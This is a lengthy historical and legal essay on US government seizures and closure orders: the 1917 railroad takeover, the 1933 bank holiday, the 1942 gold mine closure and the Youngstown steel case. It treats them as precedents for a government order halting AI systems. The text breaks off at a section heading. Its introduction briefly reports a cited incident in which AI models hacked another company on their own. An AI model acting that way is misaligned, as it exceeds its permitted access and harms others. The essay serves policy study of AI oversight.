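# Government seizures and shutdowns of private industry in the United States as precedents for halting AI

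## What seizures, priority orders and closures are

Since 1917 the United States government has repeatedly taken control of private businesses or ordered them to stop work. Presidents took over railroads, coal mines, arms factories and a mail-order retailer, mostly in wartime, and later handed them back. Federal officials have also closed every bank in the country, shut most of its gold mines and cleared its airspace within hours. These actions arose from war, labor disputes and national emergencies, but they also bear on whether an order to halt artificial intelligence systems would have a precedent, and how the government might carry it out.

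In 2026 a bipartisan group of legislators introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own. No comprehensive federal law governs AI, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Part of federal policy rests on agreement with the companies. In December 2026 six of them told the White House that they would hire outside auditors and adopt minimum internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers who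 want a kill switch have left it dangerously unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Officials had to settle the same questions in each of the earlier cases.

"Stopping AI" could mean acting on a training run, model weights, a hosted model or a data center. A training run is the long computation in which a developer produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Model weights are the resulting numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through servers that its developer or a cloud provider controls. A data center is a building full of networked computers, with the power and cooling they need, where companies train and run models on a large scale.

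Whoever controls the servers can switch off a hosted model for everyone, but no company can switch off weights that others have already copied. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two of its Claude models for all users after the government told it to cut off all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter giving that order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

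### Four instruments

The word "nationalization" often covers several different acts. In *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*, Hanna applies it to any clear shift in ownership or control, so a takeover of nineteen days and one of eighty years both count. The differences matter a good deal to anyone considering a halt (any order that stops an activity, whatever its legal form).

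In a seizure, the government takes possession or formal control of a private business, usually leaves its managers to run it, and later returns it. During the Second World War, for example, rail unions threatened to strike on December 30, 1943. President Franklin Roosevelt tried to mediate, then ordered a federal takeover of the railroads. The government commissioned the railroads' presidents as colonels and put them in charge of seven regions. Wages rose but, by Hanna's account, little else changed. The strike was averted, and the government returned the railroads to their owners on January 18, 1944.

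A priority order leaves a business in private hands but requires it to accept a government contract and fill it before anything else. An allocation order directs who may receive or use scarce materials, services or facilities. Officials now issue both under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War, but the method is older. In 1941 federal mobilization officials responded to a shortage of copper and similar metals with a series of "preference orders", which gave makers of mining machinery high priority for materials and gave mines that mattered for defense high priority for the machinery. Gold mines ended up with the lowest rating. The US Supreme Court recounted in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958) that by March 1942 the gold companies that later sued could get nothing new and were working with what they had on hand, although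 nobody had yet told them to stop mining. Control over supplies can severely restrict an activity without forbidding it, and in principle a government could do something similar to AI training runs by deciding who could obtain chips.

The prohibition came later that year as a closure order, which tells private owners to stop operating without taking their property. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilization, told the operators of gold mines it classed as nonessential to close down as fast as they could. After seven days they could break no new ore, and after sixty they could do only the upkeep that kept buildings, machinery and tunnels safe and in repair. The Board exempted small mines and required no one to give up equipment. It wanted the miners and supplies to go to copper and other metals, and had no use for the gold mines themselves.

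Permanent nationalization moves a business into public ownership with no plan to return it. The Tennessee Electric Power Company, the largest private power company in its state, sued to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development corporation created by Congress in 1933. The company lost in 1939. The Authority then bought most of the company's generating plants for about $78 million and remains one of the largest publicly owned enterprises in the country.

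Recent federal shareholdings are not seizures, priority orders or closures. The government owns 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, but it has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Those terms may give the government some influence, but they don't give it the power to make Intel stop anything.

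### Keeping production going and stopping it

Most American seizures were meant to keep a factory or mine running when a strike or a stubborn owner threatened to stop it, whereas an AI halt would be meant to stop work. Hanna's list of takeovers in the Second World War has more than sixty entries, some covering hundreds of railroads or thousands of mines, and he describes the government's main worry throughout as labor conflict that might interrupt war production. When President Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, he directed his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of them and keep them running.

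Seizures that keep a plant open are a limited guide to halting AI, because they give most of the people involved a reason to tolerate them. Workers keep earning wages, customers keep receiving goods, and the owner expects to get back a working business. A halt of AI systems would offer none of these benefits. The firm's revenue would stop on the first day, and it would lose ground to any competitor, at home or abroad, that the order did not cover. Compliance would also be harder to check, because an official can see whether steel is leaving a mill, while someone running a forbidden computation has every reason to hide it. A halt would be easier for the government in one respect, since officials would not have to learn how to run the business.

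The government has occasionally combined takeover with closure. In April 1917 the Navy took over about fifty commercial radio stations and closed all the others. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which hundreds of small mortgage lenders collapsed, Congress set up a corporation that took over and shut down 747 failed institutions with more than $400 billion in assets. But those lenders were already insolvent, so closing them was different from ordering a profitable AI company with millions of customers to halt.

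Hanna wrote his history as part of a case for taking over the large fossil fuel companies and decommissioning them, which is close in form to an AI halt. He concludes that American practice offers ample evidence of how to do it. His cases do show that presidents of both parties have taken over private firms when a crisis seemed to call for it. They are much less useful as precedents for decommissioning, because in nearly all of them the government wanted the firm to produce more, or at least to survive.

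### The constitutional rules

A president can give any of these orders only if an act of Congress or the Constitution grants the power to do so. Justice Hugo Black set out this rule for the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court case that ended Truman's steel seizure. Truman's lawyers did not rely on a statute but argued that the power followed from the president's constitutional duties taken together, including his command of the armed forces. The Court rejected that argument. Black also wrote that Congress could have authorized the seizure, since it may provide for the taking of private property for public use. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* describes as influential, sorted conflicts between president and Congress into three categories.

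In practice, then, legal authority for a halt would mostly be found in statutes. Goitein points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, and that Congress has supplied most of those he has. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring an emergency lets the president use standby powers in 137 statutory provisions. Some sound relevant to a halt because they cover shutting down or taking over communications facilities, freezing assets without a judge's approval, and controlling domestic transportation.

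Goitein, a critic of broad claims of presidential power, stresses that an emergency declaration gives a president only the powers Congress wrote into those provisions. For example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American economic sanctions, lets a president block transactions and freeze assets. He can seize property outright only when the United States is fighting or has suffered a foreign attack, and then only the property of a foreign enemy. An emergency declaration alone would therefore not settle whether he could shut an American data center.

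Even when the government has the authority to seize property, it may still have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment provides that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Lawyers call such action a taking, and a physical seizure is the obvious case. The owner may still receive less than he asks for. The War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in September 1918, in a dispute over workers the company had fired for joining a union. Hanna reports that after the war the company received about 30 percent of the compensation it had claimed and did not appeal.

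A closure can cost the government much less. The gold companies argued that the Board had taken their right to mine for as long as the order lasted. The US Supreme Court disagreed and awarded them nothing, noting that the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines or their equipment. On that reasoning, the government will probably owe compensation if it takes over a property to run it, but may owe nothing if it leaves the property with its owner and forbids its use. A government that wants to stop an activity therefore has a financial reason to prefer a closure order, though closure also gives the owners the most reason for resentment.

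A willingness to pay does not make a seizure lawful if the government lacks the authority for it. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies could recover their losses afterwards if the seizure turned out to be unlawful. The US Supreme Court replied that earlier decisions had cast doubt on whether owners could recover in such cases, and that the damage from a government takeover of a working business would be hard to measure. It therefore decided the constitutional question without waiting for a full trial.

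Congress may use only the powers that the Constitution lists, while a state has a general authority, known as the police power, to protect the health and safety of the people within its borders. State emergency laws build on the police power. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that many of them define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and allow the governor to suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The institute, which is libertarian, worries that a governor could use these powers on AI before any real emergency existed, and wants legislatures to define in advance what triggers them and how long they last.

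It is unclear whether existing state laws reach that far. In November 2026 the administration of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a power to halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards. The state does not have this power now, and the legislature would have to grant it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Even then, a state order would bind only people and companies within the state's jurisdiction, and copies of a model's weights could be stored outside it.

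### Three tests for a precedent

The fact that the government once did something does not show that it could do it again or that it did it well. Three tests help sort the cases.

An order is lawful if a court upheld it or would have upheld it. Many orders ended before any court ruled on them, so deciding whether a court would have upheld them involves some guesswork, based on the statute that officials relied on and rulings in similar cases. The absence of a ruling is weak evidence that an order was lawful when the owners had been paid well enough not to sue.

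An order is enforceable if people complied, but why they complied matters as much. The gold mine order carried fines and imprisonment for willful violators, and the Board could also cut them off from rationed materials. In other cases people obeyed because they feared troops, thought the war required it, or lost nothing by obeying. Orders are also easier to enforce when an activity has a chokepoint, meaning that all of it must pass through a few places or firms, because an order to them stops the whole activity. Some of these reasons would apply to an AI company and others would not, so reporting only that "the industry complied" is of limited use.

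An order is politically sustainable if Congress, the affected firms and the public tolerated it until it ended. Owners and newspapers can object, as long as the opposition does not force the government to back down early.

The tests can give different answers for the same order. In April 1952 the steel companies obeyed Truman's Secretary of Commerce under protest and sued him, and the government held the mills for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. The seizure secured compliance, but it was unlawful. By Hanna's account, much of Congress and the press had also opposed it, partly because Truman was politically weak by then and partly because the companies lobbied intensely against him.

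## Railroads, telephones and radio in the First World War

President Woodrow Wilson had clear statutory authority, which Truman lacked in the steel case, when he took over the railroads in December 1917. Congress had granted it sixteen months earlier, while the country was still at peace, in one clause of an Army appropriations act. The clause, which the US Supreme Court quoted in *Northern Pacific Railway Company v. North Dakota* (1919), let the president take possession of any transportation system "in time of war" and use it for troops, war material and "such other purposes connected with the emergency as may be needful or desirable". That last phrase let the government carry ordinary passengers and freight as well.

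### Taking over the railroads

By that winter the eastern railroads were jammed. Loaded cars reached the terminals faster than they were unloaded, and the waiting cars took up track and were unavailable for new shipments. According to William McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918), about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal stood on the eastern lines when he took charge as Director General of Railroads. McAdoo, who was also Secretary of the Treasury, blamed crippled locomotives and a severe winter, but competition had made things worse. To win business, railroads let shippers send out partly loaded cars, and rival lines ran passenger trains, some of them half empty, between the same cities at the same hour. A Railway War Board had tried to coordinate the companies, but Hanna writes that some of them refused to work with it and that a strike was looming.

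Wilson issued his proclamation on December 26, and it took effect at noon two days later. He took the railroads and their terminals, sleeping cars, warehouses and coastal steamships. All of it would "conclusively be deemed" in Director General McAdoo's possession "without further act or notice", so no official had to visit the 2,905 companies that owned the railroads. Their officers and employees, some 1.7 million people, had authority to carry on as before until McAdoo ordered otherwise.

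McAdoo soon separated the running of the trains from the ownership of the companies. He divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railway executive in charge of each, but required these directors and the managers under them to give up their positions with the companies. The officers who stayed with the companies looked after shareholders and creditors and had no say over operations. McAdoo claimed that 400 fewer senior officers were doing the same work, though his own table shows he had added 136 in Washington and the regional offices.

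As the sole manager of all the lines, he could drop duplicate trains, merge ticket offices and stop the railroads from soliciting traffic from one another. By September 1918 he reported that the excess of loaded cars was gone. The improvement was large, although this was his own assessment and the end of winter may have helped. He also raised wages, by as much as 43 percent for the lowest paid, and introduced an eight-hour day. He raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent to pay for these changes and for more expensive supplies.

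Railroad workers therefore had good reason to support federal control. The companies had lost the use of their property, and whether they would fight the takeover depended largely on what the government paid them.

### The rent

Wilson had promised compensation without fixing an amount. In March 1918 the US Congress, in the Federal Control Act (1918), authorized him to guarantee each railroad a yearly rent, which could not exceed its average annual operating income over the three years ending June 30, 1917:

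annual rent = (income in 1914–15 + income in 1915–16 + income in 1916–17) ÷ 3

Almost all of that period fell before the United States entered the war. The government kept whatever a railroad earned above its rent under federal control and made up any shortfall. A company could draw up to 90 percent of its estimated rent before signing a contract. If it disputed the amount, a board of three referees would hear the claim, and either side could then go to the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government.

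The Northern Pacific shows how the formula worked. *Railway earnings in 1919*, a statistical review of the industry, gives its rent, or "standard return", as $30,057,760 a year, which implies operating income of about $90.2 million over the three base years. The line earned $18,379,363 under federal control in 1919, according to the same review, so the government had to pay the remaining $11,678,397. The Union Pacific earned $9.1 million more than its rent of about $23.7 million, and the government kept the excess.

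Each contract also had to provide for maintenance, so that the government would return the railroad in substantially as good repair as it had received it. In exchange, the companies accepted limits on their dividends and whatever orders the president issued under the act. Anyone who knowingly disobeyed those orders or obstructed federal control faced a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both.

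Congress also required federal control to end within twenty-one months after the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so the twenty-one months had not begun when the government gave the railroads back. A sunset clause in an AI halt would be similarly weak if Congress tied it to an event that might never happen, such as an international agreement.

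Hanna notes that the owners did not challenge the takeover in court, as many people had expected them to. He attributes this partly to the rent, since the base years had been unusually profitable and most railroads considered the rent fair or even generous. Socialists complained that it was far too much for a system in such poor repair. The owners' decision not to sue is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a halt without compensation.

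Paying the same kind of rent during a halt would also cost more, because the government would have no revenue to set against it. If the government had idled the Northern Pacific in 1919 instead of running it, it would have had to cover the full $30 million, not just the $11.7 million shortfall. An average of past earnings also suits a mature business better than a young one. The formula would give little or nothing to a company that had lost money in the base years, however valuable its prospects. Congress partly anticipated this in 1918 by letting the president agree on a different amount where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair. An AI developer that was growing quickly but not yet profitable would presumably ask for similar treatment.

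### What it cost and how it ended

The guarantee became expensive because the railroads' costs rose much faster than their revenue. According to *Railway earnings in 1919*, the large railroads' revenue that year was 53 percent above the average for the base years, while their operating expenses were 92 percent above it. Net operating income fell from a base average of $905 million to $693 million in 1918 and $516 million in 1919, a combined shortfall of about $601 million. These figures exclude the cost of the Railroad Administration and the return the government owed on roughly $1.2 billion of new investment.

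Time magazine reported that a later Director General, James C. Davis, put the final loss considerably higher, estimating that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123,500,000 over the twenty-six months of federal operation. The railroads also claimed $768 million in damages, saying the government had not maintained their property properly. The promise of upkeep, which had helped keep the owners from objecting in 1918, became the basis for this claim.

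Managers, shippers, unions and the public had put up with the restrictions of federal control out of patriotism, but that spirit disappeared after the armistice of November 1918, according to the magazine Financial History (2024). McAdoo proposed keeping the railroads for another five years so that Congress could consider permanent reforms. The railroad unions backed the Plumb Plan, under which the government would buy the railroads and a board of workers, officials and representatives of the public would run them. Business groups and much of the press attacked the plan as too costly, and it failed in Congress.

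The owners wanted their railroads back, but argued that they could not operate them without help, given what had happened to their costs and credit. Congress agreed, and ended federal control in the *Transportation Act of 1920*. The government returned the railroads at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, as a federal appeals court later recounted in *United States v. Great Northern Railway Company*, and a guarantee of their income ran for six months from that date.

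That guarantee cost another $536 million by Davis's estimate, or about $89 million a month, roughly twice the monthly loss under federal operation. An AI company might also ask for support after losing customers and staff during a long halt, and Congress would need to decide in advance whether to provide it.

### The states' challenge

In May 1918 McAdoo set new rates for every railroad under his control, including rates for journeys within a single state, which state commissions had always regulated. North Dakota's commission tested the seizure in court in February 1919, suing to restore its own lower rates, and the state's supreme court ordered McAdoo to comply. Justice Bronson, dissenting in *State v. Northern Pacific Railway Co*, pointed out that North Dakota had accepted the federal rates without complaint during the worst of the war.

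The US Supreme Court reversed the order in June 1919. Chief Justice Edward White held that Congress had used its war power to give the federal government complete possession of the railroads, and that this included the power to set all their rates. The states, 37 of which had joined a brief in the case, could not assume that their authority survived merely because it had existed before.

The Northern Pacific asked to leave the case, telling the courts that it had no stake in the dispute because it was receiving its agreed compensation and the fares belonged to the government. No one in the lawsuit asked the government to return the railroads. The ruling is good authority that a federal takeover under a wartime statute overrides conflicting state regulation, but the Court did not have to decide what an unwilling owner could demand.

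### The telephone and telegraph companies

Congress took a similar approach to telegraphs and telephones. Early in 1918 telegraph operators threatened to strike at Western Union, which had been firing employees who joined a union. The company's president told the Senate he would prefer nationalization to a union. On July 16 Congress passed a joint resolution letting President Wilson take over any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system when he thought national security or defense required it. Six days later Wilson took over the telegraph and telephone companies and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge of them.

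As with the railroads, Burleson could leave the existing managers in place, and at first he changed little. In October the government signed contracts, backdated to the start of the takeover, under which it paid the companies fixed sums and took their revenue. The companies had welcomed the arrangement, and Hanna reports that they expected it to enrich their shareholders.

Telephone workers fared much worse than railroad workers. Burleson held down wages and opposed collective bargaining, service deteriorated, and employees went on strike. Organized labor, which had been a natural ally of public ownership, turned against it. The government had legislation ready to make the takeover permanent, but dropped the idea and returned the companies in 1919. Railroad and telephone owners both received guaranteed payments, so the difference in labor's response probably had a lot to do with how the government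 treated the employees.

South Dakota's challenge reached the US Supreme Court as *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919). Burleson had ordered new telephone rates in December 1918, after the armistice, and the state argued that no military need for them remained. Other objections attacked Wilson's motives for taking the wires at all. The Court refused to consider either his motives or whether the takeover was necessary. It held that the challengers were alleging, at most, that he had abused discretion Congress had lawfully given him, and that judges could not correct such an abuse.

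This is extremely deferential, and it would help a president defend a halt against a claim that the danger was exaggerated. But the Court deferred to Wilson only after finding that Congress had granted the power. In 1952 it found no such grant to Truman. The war also mattered in both 1919 cases, so a president acting in peacetime could not count on the same deference.

### Closing the radio stations

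The government mostly wanted radio stations off the air. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took over some commercial stations and closed the rest, along with every amateur station. Wilson relied on the Radio Act of 1912, which required a federal license to transmit. Every license carried a condition that the president could close the station in time of war or public peril, so operators had accepted the possibility of a shutdown before they began transmitting.

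Amateur radio had many operators and no central point of control. Most amateurs worked from home with equipment they had built themselves. The government could find those with licenses because the Department of Commerce published their names, call signs and addresses. In 1917 the department's inspectors could write to each one with orders to take down the antenna and disconnect the equipment. The order covered receivers as well as transmitters, and amateurs could not transmit again until the autumn of 1919.

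The register was less useful against people who only listened. Receiving had never required a license, so a person who owned only a receiver did not appear on any list, and a small set in an attic was easy to hide. For the same reasons, it is hard to know how many people kept listening. Anyone who transmitted was much easier to catch, because operators at other stations could hear the signal and work out where it came from.

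The day after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Federal Communications Commission ordered amateurs off the air, as the government had done in the First World War. Most American households owned a radio by then, and the government did not restrict listening. Some people transmitted illegally during the war, but each transmission revealed the transmitter's location. The commission's monitoring stations took bearings on unexplained signals, and its investigators used mobile equipment to track down unlicensed transmitters.

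Licensing large AI training runs could give the government a similar list of names and addresses, and the license could include consent to a shutdown. Licensing would do much less about model weights that people have already downloaded. Someone running a copy on a private computer is more like a wartime radio listener than someone operating a transmitter, because he is on no register and broadcasts nothing an inspector could trace.

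The railroad and telephone owners got their companies back, but the Navy's temporary control of radio had a lasting effect on who owned that industry. In 1918 the Navy bought patents and stations from Federal Telegraph and American Marconi, two of the leading companies. After the war it twice asked Congress to make its control permanent, and Congress refused both times. Hanna writes that the Navy would not return the business to its previous owners because of their foreign connections. The business went instead to the new Radio Corporation of America, which had close ties to General Electric.

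Congress kept the closure power when it replaced the early radio laws with the Communications Act of 1934. Section 706 still lets the president close radio stations and remove their equipment after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. He can also turn a station over to a government department, with just compensation for its owner. Congress added a similar provision for wire communication facilities in January 1942, but it applies only in a war or under a threat of war.

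A president might use the wire provision to cut users off from a hosted model. It is much less clear whether the provision would cover the computers that run the model, because Congress was writing about the transmission of messages. It would be poorly suited to stopping a training run, which can continue inside a data center with no outside connection.

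## The 1933 bank closure and the 1942 gold mine closure

President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in March 1933, and the War Production Board shut down gold mining companies in 1942. These are the clearest American precedents for ordering an industry to stop, because the government did not want to run either business. Unlike radio operators, who accepted the risk of closure when they took out their licenses, the bankers and mining companies had not agreed to that risk beforehand.

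### Closing the banks

The panic began in Michigan, whose governor closed the state's banks on February 14, 1933, to keep a large Detroit bank from failing. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that the closure set off the panic it was meant to prevent, because depositors elsewhere took it as confirmation that banks were unsafe. Over the next few weeks the public withdrew so much cash that currency in circulation rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30 percent. Other states closed their banks or limited withdrawals. By March 4, the day Roosevelt took office, the Associated Press listed banks as closed in 28 states and at least partly closed or restricted in all the others, so the industry had already largely shut down before Roosevelt ordered it to.

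Roosevelt issued the order closing the banks at 1:00 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 1933, according to Financial History (2023). It suspended all banking transactions through Thursday, except any that the Secretary of the Treasury permitted. In *Proclamation 2039*, Roosevelt (1933) blamed hoarders and foreign exchange speculators for draining the banks and said that depositors needed "a period of respite".

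Roosevelt's legal authority to close the banks was doubtful. He cited section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that let the president regulate foreign exchange and the export of coin. The country was at peace, and most of the transactions he had suspended were between Americans and their local banks. Congress met on March 9 and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* explains that Congress recognized the limits of the 1917 law. The new act extended section 5(b) to any national emergency the president declared and ratified everything he had already done under it.

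A later court decision held that the 1917 act had not authorized the bank holiday, but that Congress had made it lawful by ratifying it afterward. In 1939 a federal appeals court upheld the closing of a national bank as a reasonable response to the emergency. The government had kept the banks closed for three days on authority that might well have failed in court, but three days was too short for a lawsuit to matter. A president who halted AI systems under an ill-fitting statute could hope that Congress would ratify the order in the same way. The risk would be much larger if he expected Congress to refuse or to debate for months.

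### Reopening under license

Roosevelt had planned to reopen the banks after four days, but on March 9 he extended the closure in *Proclamation 2040*, where he could now cite the new act as approval. An executive order the next day authorized the Treasury secretary to let banks in the Federal Reserve System reopen. Bankers received the order in circulars such as the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933).

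On Sunday, March 12, Roosevelt explained the reopening schedule in a radio address. Banks that the Treasury had found sound would open on Monday in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank. Sound banks in cities with a recognized clearinghouse, where banks settled payments with one another, would open on Tuesday. Those in smaller places would open from Wednesday onward. He told listeners that their money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress.

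The Treasury could not have properly examined thousands of banks in a week. The economic historian Barrie Wigmore, whom Silber quotes, objected that it had no standards for judging which ones should reopen. Silber thinks the Emergency Banking Act gave people a better reason for confidence than the inspections did. The Act let the Federal Reserve Banks issue emergency currency against a bank's ordinary assets, without gold behind it, so a reopened bank could pay every depositor who asked. The Reserve Banks worried about losing money on these loans, and on March 11 Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. In Silber's view, this amounted to unlimited deposit insurance, and some bankers told the New York Times much the same at the time.

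Control of cash probably also helps explain why the banks obeyed. A bank that opened without a license would have had no assurance of getting new currency to pay its depositors. The act also let the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, appoint a conservator to run any national bank whose assets were impaired. Most banks also had little to gain by defying the closure, because it protected them from runs.

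When the banks reopened, people lined up to put money in. By the end of March the public had returned $1.18 billion in currency, about two-thirds of what it had withdrawn during the panic. The stock market reopened on March 15, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 15.34 percent that day. Silber tested whether this was more than the ordinary movement to be expected over the eight trading days since the last session. He used the continuously compounded return, 14.27 percent, and a normal daily variation (standard deviation) of 2.48 percent:

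t = 14.27 ÷ (2.48 × √8) ≈ 2.03

A value above about 2 is conventionally significant, and this result is barely above that. Peter Temin and Wigmore attribute the recovery in stocks that year to Roosevelt's later decision to let the dollar fall, and give the bank holiday little credit. Silber replies that they overlooked the jump on March 15. But that jump reflects everything investors had learned since March 3, so it can't show how much the guarantee contributed. The returned cash is better evidence, because depositors could have withdrawn more money but brought cash back instead.

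The initial licensing program ended on April 12 with 4,215 banks still closed, holding nearly $4 billion in deposits. Banks still needed a Treasury license for normal business long after the emergency had passed, until Truman declared in 1947 that this was no longer necessary.

A government could restart AI systems in the same way, by licensing the ones it had checked and keeping the rest shut down. But it would have more trouble convincing people that a licensed system was safe. If the Treasury mistakenly licensed a weak bank, the Federal Reserve could still supply the cash to pay depositors. A regulator that mistakenly licensed a dangerous model would have no comparable way to make up for the error.

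### Gold in private hands

After closing the banks, Roosevelt moved to recover the gold that people had withdrawn from them. On April 5, 1933, he ordered everyone to deliver most of their gold coin, bullion and gold certificates to the Federal Reserve by May 1, in exchange for other money. Each person could keep $100 in gold, along with rare coins. Violators faced fines and prison.

This order was much harder to enforce. Officials could inspect a bank's books, but they had no list of the coins people kept in drawers and safes. Prosecutions were rare, and much of the coin counted in official statistics was never turned in. Owners had probably lost, melted or exported some of it years earlier, so the missing amount is not a reliable measure of disobedience. Gold holding was diffuse, spread across many people and places with no common point of control. Model weights would be even harder to collect,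 because a person can hand over one copy and keep another.

### Closing the gold mines

The government could find gold mines more easily than gold coins. The War Production Board's closure order of October 8, 1942, known as L-208, applied to any gold mine without a serial number under the Board's system for rationing supplies. In March, the Board had withdrawn those numbers from mines that earned more than 30 percent of their revenue from gold. More than two hundred mines never got them back, so the Board already had a list of the businesses it wanted to close. The order exempted small underground mines that had produced 1,200 tons of ore or less in 1941, as long as they stayed under 100 tons a month.

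The companies had to keep records and open them to inspectors, and could appeal if the order caused exceptional hardship. The Homestake mine in South Dakota, the country's largest gold producer, stopped breaking new ore on October 15, a week after the order. It appealed, and the Board let it use up to 60 workers for six months to process ore it had already broken. The Board allowed it no new mining until it revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

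Rationing alone would not have stopped Homestake. The findings of fact in the mine owners' later lawsuit, published with Chief Judge Jones's dissent in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, show that the company had enough supplies to last through the whole closure, except for explosives, which it could easily buy. The Central Eureka mine in California had enough for two or three years. The order worked because it prohibited the mine owners from using supplies they already had. An AI company with full data centers could likewise keep training models on its existing chips for some time if the government cut off its supply of new ones.

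### The miners who went elsewhere

L-208 stopped the mining but largely failed in its main purpose, which was to move miners to other metals. The Army was so short of copper for ammunition that it was preparing to furlough 4,000 soldiers to work in the mines, and it did not want to release them while gold mines were still operating. At a meeting on October 1, a Board official told the gold companies that they employed between 10,000 and 12,000 men. The companies objected that this was far too high, and a recount found only 3,270. Of these, 896 were underground miners or muckers, who load the broken rock, and about 300 of them would have to stay behind to keep the mines safe, leaving roughly 600. Two days after the Board received the new figures, the under secretaries of war and the navy were still writing of two or three thousand men.

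The government had no power to make these men work in copper mines. The War Manpower Commission, which tried to steer workers into essential industries, told employers in Alaska and west of the Mississippi to hire former gold miners only through the federal employment service. With some exceptions, the service was supposed to send them to mines and smelters producing the metals the government wanted. But copper mines offered low wages and poor conditions, and many gold miners were older men with families and houses. Some stayed home, and most of the younger ones went to better-paid war industries or into the armed forces.

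The Board later estimated that no more than 100 gold miners moved to other mines and stayed at least a year. At Homestake, 178 men took jobs at the Anaconda copper mine in Montana, about 500 miles away, and more than 100 of them left before the end of the year. Another 51 went to a molybdenum mine in Colorado, where six stayed a year. The order still did some good, since a Board review in 1944 concluded that most of the released workers had probably found jobs more valuable to the war than gold mining. But an order to stop work gives a government little control over where the workers go next. Researchers at a halted AI company could join one that the order didn't cover, including one abroad.

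The closure left more than 750 homes and apartments empty in and around Lead, the city beside the Homestake mine, and cost South Dakota about a tenth of its annual revenue. Twenty-one western senators asked Roosevelt to suspend the order, pointing out that Canada and South Africa were still mining gold, and the United States continued to ship equipment to mines in both countries. The Board still kept the order in place for more than two and a half years. It could probably do so because the country was at war and the losses fell on a few remote places. Halting widely used AI systems would affect many more voters.

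### Why the mine owners received nothing

The owners first sued the government over the order in 1950. In 1952 Congress passed a special act that let them bring claims even though the time limit had expired. The government estimated that $30 million to $60 million was at stake. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (Littleton, 1956), the Court of Claims ruled for six of the companies. The stated purpose of L-208 was to conserve scarce materials, which the Board had statutory power to allocate. Judge Littleton, writing for the majority, concluded that nobody responsible for the order had believed this was its purpose, because earlier orders had already cut off the mines' supplies. He wrote that the Board had wanted the miners, and that to get them it had taken away the owners' right to mine and sell gold.

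The Supreme Court reversed this decision in 1958. Justice Harold Burton accepted that freeing miners for other work was the Board's main purpose, but not its only one. He thought the Board could properly consider how its control of materials would affect the supply of labor. The Board had not occupied the gold mines, whereas the government had taken possession of the coal mines for which it later had to pay compensation. Burton treated the owners' losses as a side effect of lawful, temporary wartime regulation.

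Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms forced a lawful, productive industry to shut down at severe economic cost. The mines could be used only for mining, so the owners had lost all profitable use of them. The government had obtained all it wanted, which was idle mines and unemployed miners. Harlan saw no practical difference between this and a seizure, and thought compensation should not depend on whether officials had planted an American flag on the property.

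Harlan's argument is strong on the economics, and an AI company would have good reason to repeat it. But a data center has more uses than a gold mine, so its owner would still have something to sell under an order against training certain models. An order to switch off the whole building would be closer to the situation he described.

Two judges on the Court of Claims thought the Board had no authority to close a mine at all. Chief Judge Marvin Jones believed, however, that its valid controls on materials would have closed the mines anyway. Judge Don Laramore concluded that the owners should have asked a court to block the closure instead of seeking compensation afterwards. Jones doubted that this was practical in wartime, when a company that sued would appear to be hindering the war effort. An AI company facing a halt in peacetime would have less reason to hold back. After *Central Eureka*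 it could not count on being paid later, so it would probably ask a judge within days to block the order.

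## Plant seizures in the Second World War and Montgomery Ward

The gold mining companies obeyed the government during the war and sued it afterwards, but Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, resisted during the war, and the government seized his company twice. Federal officials had been taking over factories since June 1941, and most owners had tolerated this.

### North American Aviation

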